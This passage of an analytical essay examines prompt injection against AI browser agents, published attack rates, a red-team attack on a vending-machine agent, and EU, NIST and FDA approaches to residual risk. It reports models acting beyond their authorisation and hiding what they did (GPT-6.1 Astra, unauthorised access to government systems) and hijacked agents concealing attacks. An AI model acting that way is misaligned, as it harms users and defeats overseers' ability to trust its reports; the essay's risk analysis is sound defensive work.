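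Earlier results of zero have not lasted either. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. By July, attacks in Anthropic's coding test succeeded against Opus 4.8, a newer model, in 38 of 40 scenarios when the model ran without extended reasoning. The two tests may have differed, but a stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a more vulnerable model. An outside test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher later succeeded in most of a small sample.

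PromptArmor's 10% attack rate for Opus 5 is weaker evidence against the headline than it looks, because it comes from office tasks, not the Chrome extension in auto mode. It shows that the model still follows planted instructions fairly often when they fit the task, so a good part of the protection in the browser has to come from the layers around the model.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

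Nothing so far measures E, the number of planted instructions that agents encounter. In laboratory tests, the experimenters set E. Anthropic's browser environments, for example, expose the agent to an attack every time, which is right for measuring p but doesn't show how often a user's agent would encounter one.

There are roughly three ways to estimate how often agents encounter real attacks, and each has a bias. Scanning the web for planted instructions gives a count of pages, but the harm depends partly on whether agents visit them, so one instruction in a busy comment section may do more harm than a thousand pages that no agent visits. Scans also don't cover inboxes. Counting the alarms that deployed safeguards raise comes closer to measuring real encounters, but the counts include false alarms. They also miss attacks that the safeguards fail to recognise, which makes them least reliable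 for the attacks that matter most. Confirmed losses are the most solid evidence of harm, but they leave out losses that nobody notices or traces to the agent.

AI companies are well placed to do the second kind of count. Anthropic trains its models on attacks from automated attackers, red-teamers and "real-world monitoring", so it does collect attacks from actual use. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks it has seen, the number of sessions it monitored, or the share of attacks that worked. Even a rough rate of attacks per million sessions would help users judge the risk more than a more precise success rate would.

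The published test closest to a field trial was an attack on an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and handling orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. Once its attacks worked in the simulation, GPT-Red used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its aims. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested. The stakes were small and the attacker had permission, but the case shows that an attacker without full knowledge of a system can perfect an attack elsewhere before using it on the live product, so limiting attempts on the live product would not have helped.

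Confirmed losses are likely to undercount the real ones because users may not notice a successful attack. In the Gray Swan competition, more than 8,000 attacks succeeded, nearly all under a rule that the agent's reply must not give them away. Users could in principle find out what happened from the log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. The user whose agent hid the email about the contract deadline would see a summary of an inbox with nothing urgent in it. After missing the deadline weeks later, they would probably have no reason to suspect the agent.

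## How AI companies decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

Each company has to decide from figures like these whether an agent is safe enough to sell. Public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI use four different tests of acceptable risk: whether the risk is below a numerical threshold, whether the agent improves on an earlier version, how it compares with a human who can also be deceived, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. The companies seldom say which test they are applying, although a product can pass one and fail another.

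### Four tests of acceptable risk

A numerical threshold is a level of risk, set before the results are in, above which the company will not release. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is a scheme under which AI companies describe how they manage risk. In its submission, OpenAI said it compares risks with "defined risk thresholds" and then sorts them into acceptable risks, risks that need mitigation, and unacceptable risks. Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold only if they know the number. OpenAI's long December 2025 post on Atlas's security gives no such number for prompt injection.

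When Anthropic widened access to its browser extension in November 2025, it said that a fall in attack rates had "informed our decision". The extension had no earlier version when it was first released in August, so Anthropic compared it with Computer Use, an older feature that lets Claude see the user's screen, and called the new rate of 11.2% a meaningful improvement. OpenAI made a similar case for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing only for improvement sets no maximum acceptable rate, so a fall from 50% to 40% would pass.

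OpenAI's stated goal for Atlas is that users should be able to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". In March 2026 OpenAI compared an agent to a customer service worker whom callers try to manipulate. Employers know that such workers sometimes get fooled, so they limit what any one of them can give away, and OpenAI likewise wants to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. Holding the agent strictly to a human standard would require knowing how often people fall for the same emails, and the Atlas post does not include that measurement.

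Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke most openly about weighing benefit against harm. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). Jain wanted the model to stay within the scope of its task without becoming lazy when it "hits friction". An agent that asked for approval before every click would be hard to hijack but not very useful. The company deciding on the trade-off earns the revenue, but much of the harm falls on users and the people they correspond with.

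### The release of Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic justified its browser extension pilot partly by saying that browser agents were inevitable and that other companies' versions were already appearing. It also wanted feedback from real use. It looked for trusted testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Before offering the extension more widely, Anthropic wanted to get the attack rates "much closer to zero", but it didn't say how close or on which test.

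Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* give the dates of what followed:

| Date | Who could use it | Some of what Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, an expensive plan | The first version |
| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| September 29, 2025 | The remaining Max subscribers on the waiting list | Work across several tabs at once |
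| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | Scheduled tasks, and plans that run without further questions once the user approves them |
| December 18, 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | Workflows that the user records and Claude repeats |

The number of testers rose tenfold in three weeks, and the notes include no new attack rate for either September expansion. Figures released in November showed that an automated attacker succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the August safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones, a 7.6-fold drop. But the number of users had grown at least tenfold. If each user's agent met planted instructions as often as before, the expected number of hijacks would have risen by at least 30% (10 ÷ 7.6 ≈ 1.3), even though each user was much safer. The risk per user matters to a subscriber deciding whether to install the extension,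 but an attacker deciding whether the product is worth targeting cares about the total.

The 1.4% was also the best result on the chart. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had made the default model in October for its speed, scored 2.4% with the same safeguards.

The attack rate fell, but the harm a hijacked agent could do probably grew. Scheduled tasks and approved plans let Claude work for longer without anyone watching. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked financial sites outright, but by November 2026 Claude could open them if the user gave permission, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Better safeguards may well justify both changes, but it is not obvious that the overall risk fell.

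Neither the August nor the November announcement gives an attack success rate that would have stopped the release. A fixed limit would have been hard to apply, because Anthropic changed the test between the two. With a limit of 2%, Opus 4.5 would have passed in November at 1.4% and failed against the harder attacks of 2026 at 16.7%. Anthropic could avoid this problem by committing to a procedure instead of a fixed test. For example, before each expansion it could publish the success rate at which it would not go ahead, then give an outside team a set budget to attack the product afresh.

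Anthropic later declared the product generally available, though its safety page still listed the Chrome version as a beta in November 2026. On that page, Anthropic reports an attack rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against known techniques and warns that new ones may get through and that "the risk is not zero." In its own tests, Anthropic has met the condition it set in August 2025, but that condition was so loose that rates of 1.4%, 0.08% and zero would all have met it.

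### Atlas, dots, Chrome and Windows

When OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, emphasised systems for finding and blocking attack campaigns quickly, in a statement that Willison went through point by point. By this argument, how long a successful attack keeps working matters more than the attack rate on launch day. The retraining against the resignation-letter attack came two months after the launch, so the version in use until then had presumably been vulnerable to it. OpenAI again appealed to the improvement test when it promised to make Atlas "meaningfully more secure with every iteration".

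OpenAI's next general-purpose agents, called dots, are always on and "built to handle everything", according to *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026). Each dot has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for a dot and a separate check that OpenAI runs before it acts. Users give a dot goals and ongoing responsibility, the kind of broad request that OpenAI had advised Atlas users to avoid. That advice can't protect someone who uses a dot as intended, so OpenAI's case for dots has to rest on the new safeguards.

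Google explained its reasoning in a December 2025 security post, before it released its Chrome agent to the public. The post describes several layers of defence. A second model checks each proposed action without seeing the web page, the browser restricts which sites the agent may use for a given task, and the user confirms purchases. Techzine reported that Google and Anthropic both think defence requires layered security and continuous stress testing.

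The layers stop more attacks when they fail independently. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the attacks that get past one check also get past the other, the figure stays near 10%. Google's second model should fail more independently than most checks, because an attacker can't send it instructions directly through the page.

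Microsoft relied mainly on users' consent. When it began testing agents in Windows in late 2025, it left the features off by default, warned about "cross-prompt injection" (its name for indirect prompt injection), and recommended that people turn them on only if they understood the security implications. This approach leaves the judgement to the user, so it doesn't really fit any of the four tests.

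### What frontier safety frameworks cover

The companies have formal rules for holding back a model, but they wrote them for much larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level the commitment also covers development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

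OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating triggered stronger safeguards, but it covers only what the model can do and does not measure how easily a stranger can take it over.

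A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI's summary, it covers areas that include offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The threshold for a systemic risk is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. One hijacked inbox would fall far below that threshold. At $5,000 per victim, the invented figure used earlier, an incident would need 200,000 victims to reach $1 billion. Text planted on a very popular page might conceivably affect that many people, though it's unclear whether stolen money would count as property damage.

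Ordinary hijacking presumably belongs with what OpenAI (2025) calls "non-frontier risks", which the company handles through external testing, security controls, usage policies and monitoring. These mitigations don't define when the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the dangers of released models under misuse and misalignment. Prompt injection fits neither category well, since the user isn't misusing anything and the model has no hidden aim. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrate on catastrophic harm.

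The separation may not last, because someone who hijacks a model with Critical hacking skills can use those skills, at least until a safeguard stops them.

### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI has held back a release over much smaller harms than the frameworks describe. On September 28, 2026, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that can browse the web and use apps by itself, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Young (2026) writes in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

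OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Citing an interview Jain gave to *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that, in testing, the model had used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking and had tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

To a user, this would look much like a hijacking, because in both cases the agent does something the user never authorised and then gives a misleading account of it. The difference is whether the action originates with the model or with a stranger's text. Why, then, did OpenAI withhold a model over its own misconduct while selling agents that can be hijacked?

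One likely reason is that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as Kobie reported, whereas browser agents have usually shown some improvement in resisting prompt injection. OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Another difference is that OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra and go on selling GPT-6 Astra, but every general-purpose agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, so a company that applied the same strictness to that flaw would have no such agent to sell.

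Publicity may also have played a part. OpenAI was then apologising for incidents in June in which its models had entered Australian government systems without authorisation. Those incidents harmed outsiders whose prime minister could complain on their behalf, whereas an injection typically harms a single customer.

Jain named the areas where the model fell short but did not say what level it had to reach. Young reported that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute welcomed the decision and argued that independent, government-approved regulators should also verify safety. OpenAI launched dots the day after the announcement.

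### The argument for shipping

The companies give five main reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and critics have disputed all of them. The companies say that the benefits are large, the risk is small and falling, they learn things from real use that tests cannot show, users can choose for themselves, and nobody has solved the problem of scams either.

Even Willison, a firm opponent, called the demand for browser automation "significant" in August 2025 and said he could see why. Anthropic's staff had found early versions of its agent useful for managing calendars, drafting email replies and filing expense reports. But Anthropic also strongly advises users against letting Claude handle financial accounts, legal documents, health information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Users who follow this advice lose many of the most valuable uses. Companies therefore can't justify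 shipping an agent by counting the benefits of full access but only the risks of restricted access.

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised security chiefs to block AI browsers for the time being, judging that the risks for organisations outweighed the benefits. One reply is that employers now have options between blocking the product and allowing everything, because Anthropic let administrators set lists of permitted and forbidden sites that same month. A short list of permitted sites keeps out most text planted on the web, but not text that arrives by email on a permitted site.

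In his best-known objection, Willison called the 11.2% attack rate of the first Claude for Chrome "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without completely reliable protection. The rate has since fallen a long way, which Anthropic can cite in its defense, but a better mitigation is still not the fix Willison asked for. They disagree about whether an agent needs a guarantee at all. That depends a good deal on what the agent can reach, which may include emails, personal data and passwords, according to George Chalhoub of University College London, quoted in Fortune (2025).

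Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has demonstrated injections against many commercial agents, thinks that AI companies are getting used to unreliable models and mistaking the absence of a disaster for safety. In December 2025 he called this the "normalisation of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan had used to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA engineers had seen damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and they gradually accepted it as normal because those flights came back safely.

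The comparison is partly unfair to the companies. Anthropic pays people to break its product and publishes how often they succeed, which is better evidence than a run of good luck. Rehberger's description fits the September 2025 expansions better than the November one, because in September Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold without publishing a new measurement.

Anthropic argues for learning from real use on the grounds that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content turns up. This is a good reason for a pilot, but a small pilot teaches more about ordinary browsing than about attacks. If one session in 100,000 met a planted instruction (a rate invented for illustration), a thousand testers with ten sessions a week each would meet about one attack every ten weeks. To learn from real attacks quickly, a company has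 to expose many more people to them. OpenAI's experience also suggests that companies can find new attacks without exposing users to them. Its automated attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in human red-teaming nor in outside reports, and the company hopes to keep finding attacks in the laboratory before they appear in real use.

One objection to relying on users to choose is that they can't choose well. Willison doesn't think it reasonable to expect "end users to make good decisions about the security risks". The published attack rates support his view, since the 1.4% figure could have misled even a careful reader. VentureBeat observed that OpenAI's safety advice pushed significant responsibility back to businesses and their users. Anthropic's original pilot came closer to offering a real choice than a product open to every paying customer does, because its testers were selected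 and warned beforehand. Even a well-informed user can consent only to their own risk. If a hijacked agent forwards a confidential email, it also harms the person who wrote the email, who never agreed to the risk.

In August 2025, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against prompt injection and that most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist. The charge of pretending no longer fits Anthropic or OpenAI, which discuss the problem at length. They largely accept that agents are not secure against prompt injection but ship them anyway, on the grounds that society also lives with scams.

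### Testing the scam analogy on scale

People keep using email and telephones even though some of them will be cheated, and few would call that irrational. It would seem reasonable to tolerate the same risk from an agent that resisted deception as well as a careful person. Unlike people, however, copies of a model mostly fall for the same tricks.

If a million people receive the same fraudulent email and each independently has a 0.1% chance of falling for it, about 1,000 will, give or take about 60. If a million copies of one model read the email instead, and there is a 0.1% chance that it fools the model and therefore every copy, the expected number of victims is still 1,000. But on average, one such email in 1,000 would fool all million copies, and the rest would fool none.

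An attacker who can test texts in private can improve on a 0.1% chance of success per text. After 1,000 different texts, the chance of having found at least one that works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the attacker need only send that one. If every copy of a model responded identically, that text would work on all of them. A fraudster who writes to humans can also test different versions, but even the best will deceive only some readers. Real models fall between these two cases. Their output is partly random and users' tasks differ, so a text that works does so on some fraction of the copies that read it.

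Scale also helps the defender. If r agents read the text each hour and a fraction s of them obey, the number of victims is roughly

r × s × T,

where T is the number of hours until the company blocks the attack. With 10,000 readers an hour, half of whom obey, an attack that lasts two hours claims 10,000 victims, and one that lasts 30 days claims 3.6 million. (These figures are invented too.) Nobody can update the whole human population overnight, which is why some frauds have worked for generations. A company can update every copy of its model at once. Willison liked this part of OpenAI's plan, because the company can watch its entire user base for new attacks and leave each one only a small window.

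mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) argues that attackers now generate working prompts automatically and never run out of them, so blocking one more is "not a defense strategy it's a PR strategy". This is too harsh on OpenAI's later practice of retraining the model against a whole family of attacks, but the model is still vulnerable to each new family until it is retrained.

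The company also has to notice an attack before it can block it, and that takes longer when the agent hides the attack from its user. A person who loses money to a scam usually finds out and may warn others. OpenAI's account of its rapid response loop doesn't give a typical value of T, and without one it's hard to say whether a million identical agents are safer than a million different people.

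## What laws and official guidance accept as remaining risk

So far the companies have chosen their own standards for acceptable risk. Laws and official guidance set other standards, some of which will become binding in the EU from December 2027. None requires zero risk, but they differ on who judges the remaining risk and whether cost can justify leaving it.

Suppose a company wants to sell consumers a browser extension with an agent that reads web pages and email, sends messages and fills in forms. In the company's own tests, with every safeguard on, 0.08% of attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads succeed, the same rate Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8. The company warns customers that new attack techniques may succeed more often. Could it sell this agent?

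### The AI Act: a risk "judged to be acceptable"

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. The provider, the company that markets the system under its own name, must manage risk throughout the system's life. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

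Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable, but it doesn't define "acceptable", set a numerical threshold or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, because it has to run the risk management system. For most high-risk uses the provider also certifies its own compliance, though national authorities can later inspect its documents and disagree.

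Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and also inform the people who deploy the system. A warning therefore can't replace a feasible safeguard. For the browser agent, this favours blocking bank websites over publishing a help page that advises users to avoid them. Revoking the agent's email tool whenever the agent reads a stranger's message would be technically easy but would ruin the product. Article 9 mentions "an appropriate balance" between measures but doesn't settle whether the product must remain useful.

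Providers must also test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Anthropic and OpenAI have published no such threshold for prompt injection. If the extension's maker had set a threshold of 0.1% beforehand, its agent would pass, but the maker would have chosen the threshold, the attackers and the number of attempts. Article 9 doesn't require the maker to publish the threshold, though an authority could object that it was too lax for the product's purpose.

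Another paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. The last 0.08% likely still falls under the article, though a company might argue otherwise because nobody knows how to remove it. Design can reduce the risk of hijacking, and the rule on residual risk would be pointless if it didn't apply to the risk that remains.

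These rules probably don't apply to the extension. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, for example in employment, education, credit assessment or critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a product such as a medical device. A general browser agent has no such purpose, but an employer could give it one by using it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to judge a hijack risk that it did not create and would struggle to measure.

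An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus has also postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. It entered into force six days before that date. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems in the listed fields from December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports, and to AI embedded in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

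### The Cyber Resilience Act and "known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The extension is more likely to come under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of hardware and software. The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* require products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This requirement applies from December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. The duty to report attacks already under way has applied since September 2026.

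The Act covers browser extensions and downloaded apps as products, but generally not services that people only visit through a web page, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* explains. The extension's language model runs on remote servers, but the Act may still cover it. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm Schutzwerk, gives three conditions for treating remote software as part of the product: it processes data at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the maker developed it or took responsibility for its development.

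If the extension's maker also trained the model, all three hold. A start-up that rents a standard model from another company would more likely have to treat the model as a third-party component, and check and contain the risks it brings. An agent used only through a web page would generally fall outside the Act, even if an attacker could do the same damage with it.

Prompt injection fits the definition of a known exploitable vulnerability very well, if that definition is taken literally. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". According to the European Commission, a vulnerability can become known through the maker's own tests, a researcher's report or prominent coverage in reliable media. The extension's maker has measured prompt injection, published the result and warned its customers. If prompt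 injection as a class counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, no installed browser agent of this kind could lawfully go on sale in the EU after the deadline.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The requirement isn't absolute, because it applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's risk assessment. The Commission accepts that makers cannot eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Security databases also list general types of weakness separately from flaws in specific products. The Common Weakness Enumeration has an entry for the failure to neutralise hostile input to a language model. A flaw in a specific product, such as the one behind the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, gets its own number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. A maker can be expected to fix any flaws on that second list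 that affect its product before release.

On this narrower reading, each working attack would count as a known vulnerability, but the class they belong to would not. The 0.08% rate came from a single successful attack, which the maker would have to deal with before release. It could then sell an agent that remained open to attacks nobody had found. This reading seems more workable, but it rewards a company for not looking very hard. The Act counters this by requiring regular tests, and Orrick reports that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the requirement doesn't apply yet.

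Even if the ban on known vulnerabilities doesn't cover this class, the product must still have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The Commission approved guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026, but won't formally adopt it until the translations are ready. The guidance isn't binding, but it is stricter than the companies are. According to Orrick's summary, makers must measure residual risk against a regulatory threshold, not against their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

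This would rule out some of the companies' arguments. A lower attack rate than last year's is no defence if the level is still inappropriate, and neither is the fact that competitors sell something similar. The extension's maker could try to narrow the intended purpose to trusted websites, but using a browser on the open web is foreseeable. Schutzwerk discusses the similar case of a control system sold with the note "operate in trusted networks only", and concludes that the note can't replace authentication.

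The threshold still isn't defined as a number, so the maker has to argue that 0.08% is appropriate, and an authority has to decide whether to accept that argument. The argument would be easier to make for an agent without access to a bank account.

The rules on timing also assume that a fix will eventually exist. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a maker that finds an exploitable vulnerability shortly before release may weigh the danger against a genuine reason to delay the fix briefly, such as a slightly later update that would also repair other flaws. For products already on sale, a playbook from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, offers four choices: fix the vulnerability now, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period, or defer it with a documented reason. The maker should record each decision with a named owner and a review date, and track the risk until a release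 fixes it. A maker could do this for prompt injection, but nobody could say when a release would fix it.

### Advice that starts from a successful attack

In an article published by Britain's NCSC, David C. writes that a system "may not be a good use case" for a language model if its security can't tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation. To estimate the impact, he imagines giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. This sets p, the chance that an injection succeeds, to 1 in the formula for expected harm, E × p × L. The drop in that chance from 11.2% to 0.08% then makes no difference, and only a smaller L helps.

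The extension fails this test for most people's inboxes, because few would let a stranger read their email and send replies, even once. An agent that could only read public pages and write a summary would pass, since the worst outcome is a bad summary. David C also endorses a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send mail from the account, because the stranger can't.

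This is advice to developers, and David C doesn't say how much risk is too much. He aligns his practical steps with ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification on AI security from the European standards body ETSI. The specification uses mandatory language but binds only those who adopt it or agree to it by contract. It accepts that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after controls. When developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell end users. The extension's maker could satisfy this provision with a candid warning. Operators may also choose controls that match their own risk tolerance. The Commission doesn't accept risk tolerance as a defence under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a company could follow the specification and still sell a product that the law forbids.

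The most restrictive official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC, the American agencies CISA and NSA, and agencies from Canada and New Zealand. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests they consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

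One of its scenarios shows why the agencies worry about access more than attack rates. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step. The damage would be the same even if the agent resisted 99.92% of planted instructions, as long as this one attack got through.

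In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals, after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The cause was the agent's own misjudgement, not an injection, but the same limit on tasks would reduce the harm from both. Most people's email is sensitive because it contains medical appointments, password resets and other people's confidences, so consumers who followed the advice strictly would have little reason to connect an agent to an inbox. But the advice is not binding, and the company selling the extension breaks no rule if its customers ignore it.

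The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and expressly does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation sets its own. It does recommend documenting the remaining risks for buyers and end users. In January 2025, the NIST body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommended that tests for agent hijacking adapt attacks to the system under test and count repeated attempts. It also recommended examining results task by task, because running malicious code is much worse than sending a harmless email. Such tests help a company measure its risk but don't determine whether an agent is safe enough to sell.

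Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, also voluntary, in January 2026. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deploying it. It also gives end users some responsibility for using agents properly. The extension's maker could follow the framework by restricting the agent and explaining the restrictions, without having to bring the attack rate below a set level.

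### How medical device makers sort their vulnerabilities

Makers of pacemakers and infusion pumps have faced such decisions for longer, with lives at stake. In December 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, its guidance for devices already on the market. It recommends that manufacturers classify the risk from each vulnerability as controlled or uncontrolled. The risk is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is sufficiently low, given the safeguards in place, and uncontrolled if it is unacceptably high.

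The method works like this:

1. The manufacturer rates how easy the vulnerability is to exploit. The FDA suggests a scoring system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which considers whether an attack works over a network, how complex it is, whether it needs an account or help from the user, and whether a fix exists.
2. It rates how badly a successful attack could hurt a patient, on a scale such as negligible, minor, serious, critical and catastrophic. Negligible means inconvenience or passing discomfort, serious means an injury that needs professional treatment, and catastrophic means death.
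3. It places the vulnerability on a grid of exploitability against severity. Low on both counts is controlled and high on both is uncontrolled. The FDA draws no exact line through the middle, but the manufacturer still has to choose one of the two labels.

The FDA uses exploitability because the probability of a cyberattack is hard to estimate from past events. It also mentions using a reasonable worst-case estimate or setting the probability to 1, as David C does.

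The grid's severity scale has to change before it can be applied to the browser agent, because the FDA counts only harm to patients and its guidance leaves out the loss of confidential information. A fair version for consumers would rate a loss as minor if the user can undo it alone, serious if undoing it takes a bank or a lawyer, and critical if it is permanent.

Exploitability scores as medium or higher because the attack works over a network, needs no account on the victim's computer and has no complete fix. The user has to ask the agent to read something, but that is a normal use of the agent. In the maker's favour, a working attack takes skill and many attempts. The scoring system has no entry for a 0.08% success rate, so the rate counts only as a sign of complexity, and the maker loses that advantage once someone publishes an attack text that works.

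| What the hijacked agent does | Severity after translation | Likely result at medium exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Archives a newsletter | Negligible | Controlled |
| Adds an unwanted item to a shopping basket | Minor | Controlled |
| Sends a letter of resignation | Serious | Doubtful, probably uncontrolled |
| Sends a stranger the user's medical records | Critical | Uncontrolled |

An agent that can do all four would have to be rated by the worst of them, so the extension's risk is uncontrolled. If the extension had no access to email, its risk might well be rated as controlled, even though the model and attack rate would be exactly the same.

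When a vulnerability in a medical device poses an uncontrolled risk, the FDA expects the manufacturer to act as quickly as possible. It does not intend to enforce its usual reporting requirement if nobody has died or been seriously harmed and the manufacturer belongs to a group that shares information about such threats, tells customers about the problem and interim protections within 30 days, and reduces the risk to an acceptable level within 60 days. Since 2023, a federal statute has required makers of connected medical devices to plan updates for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, so part of the FDA's distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risks now has legal force.

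Under the FDA's method, a manufacturer that can't fix a flaw must still find another way to reduce the harm. Sixty days is plenty of time for a company to withdraw a tool, block a group of websites or require approval before every message, even if it can't fix prompt injection.

The case for accepting a known vulnerability is weaker for browser agents than for medical devices. A patient may be safer with a vulnerable pacemaker than with none, so a doctor can reasonably accept a risk that would be absurd in a toy. For most people, a browser agent saves time on tasks they could do themselves, such as answering email. Some disabled users benefit much more, which a regulator weighing benefits should count.

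### A fixed bar or a reasonable one

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required "any" residual risk to be acceptable and required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this approach unworkable and backed European Parliament amendments that would add reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. It also wanted more guidance from regulators and a larger role for the people affected. Parliament's version would have required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act dropped "reasonably" from that test, but it limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate. It also replaced "as far as possible" with a standard of technical feasibility.

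*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the result using the safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents.

The earlier invented example shows how this would work for an agent. Ten million planted instructions a year cost users $400,000, so a safeguard that halved the losses would save $200,000 a year. If the safeguard cost $1 million a year, the maker could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate. With a billion planted instructions a year, the same safeguard would save $20 million, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. The duty depends on how often agents meet attacks. The companies have not published that number, so outsiders can't check a judgement of what is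 reasonable.

A fixed limit on the attack success rate avoids that problem, but it would treat an agent that looks up recipes the same as one that can empty a bank account, so it would probably ban harmless products or permit dangerous ones. Strict limits are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a company needs about 30,000 independent trials without a successful attack, and a new kind of attack could still push the rate above the limit.

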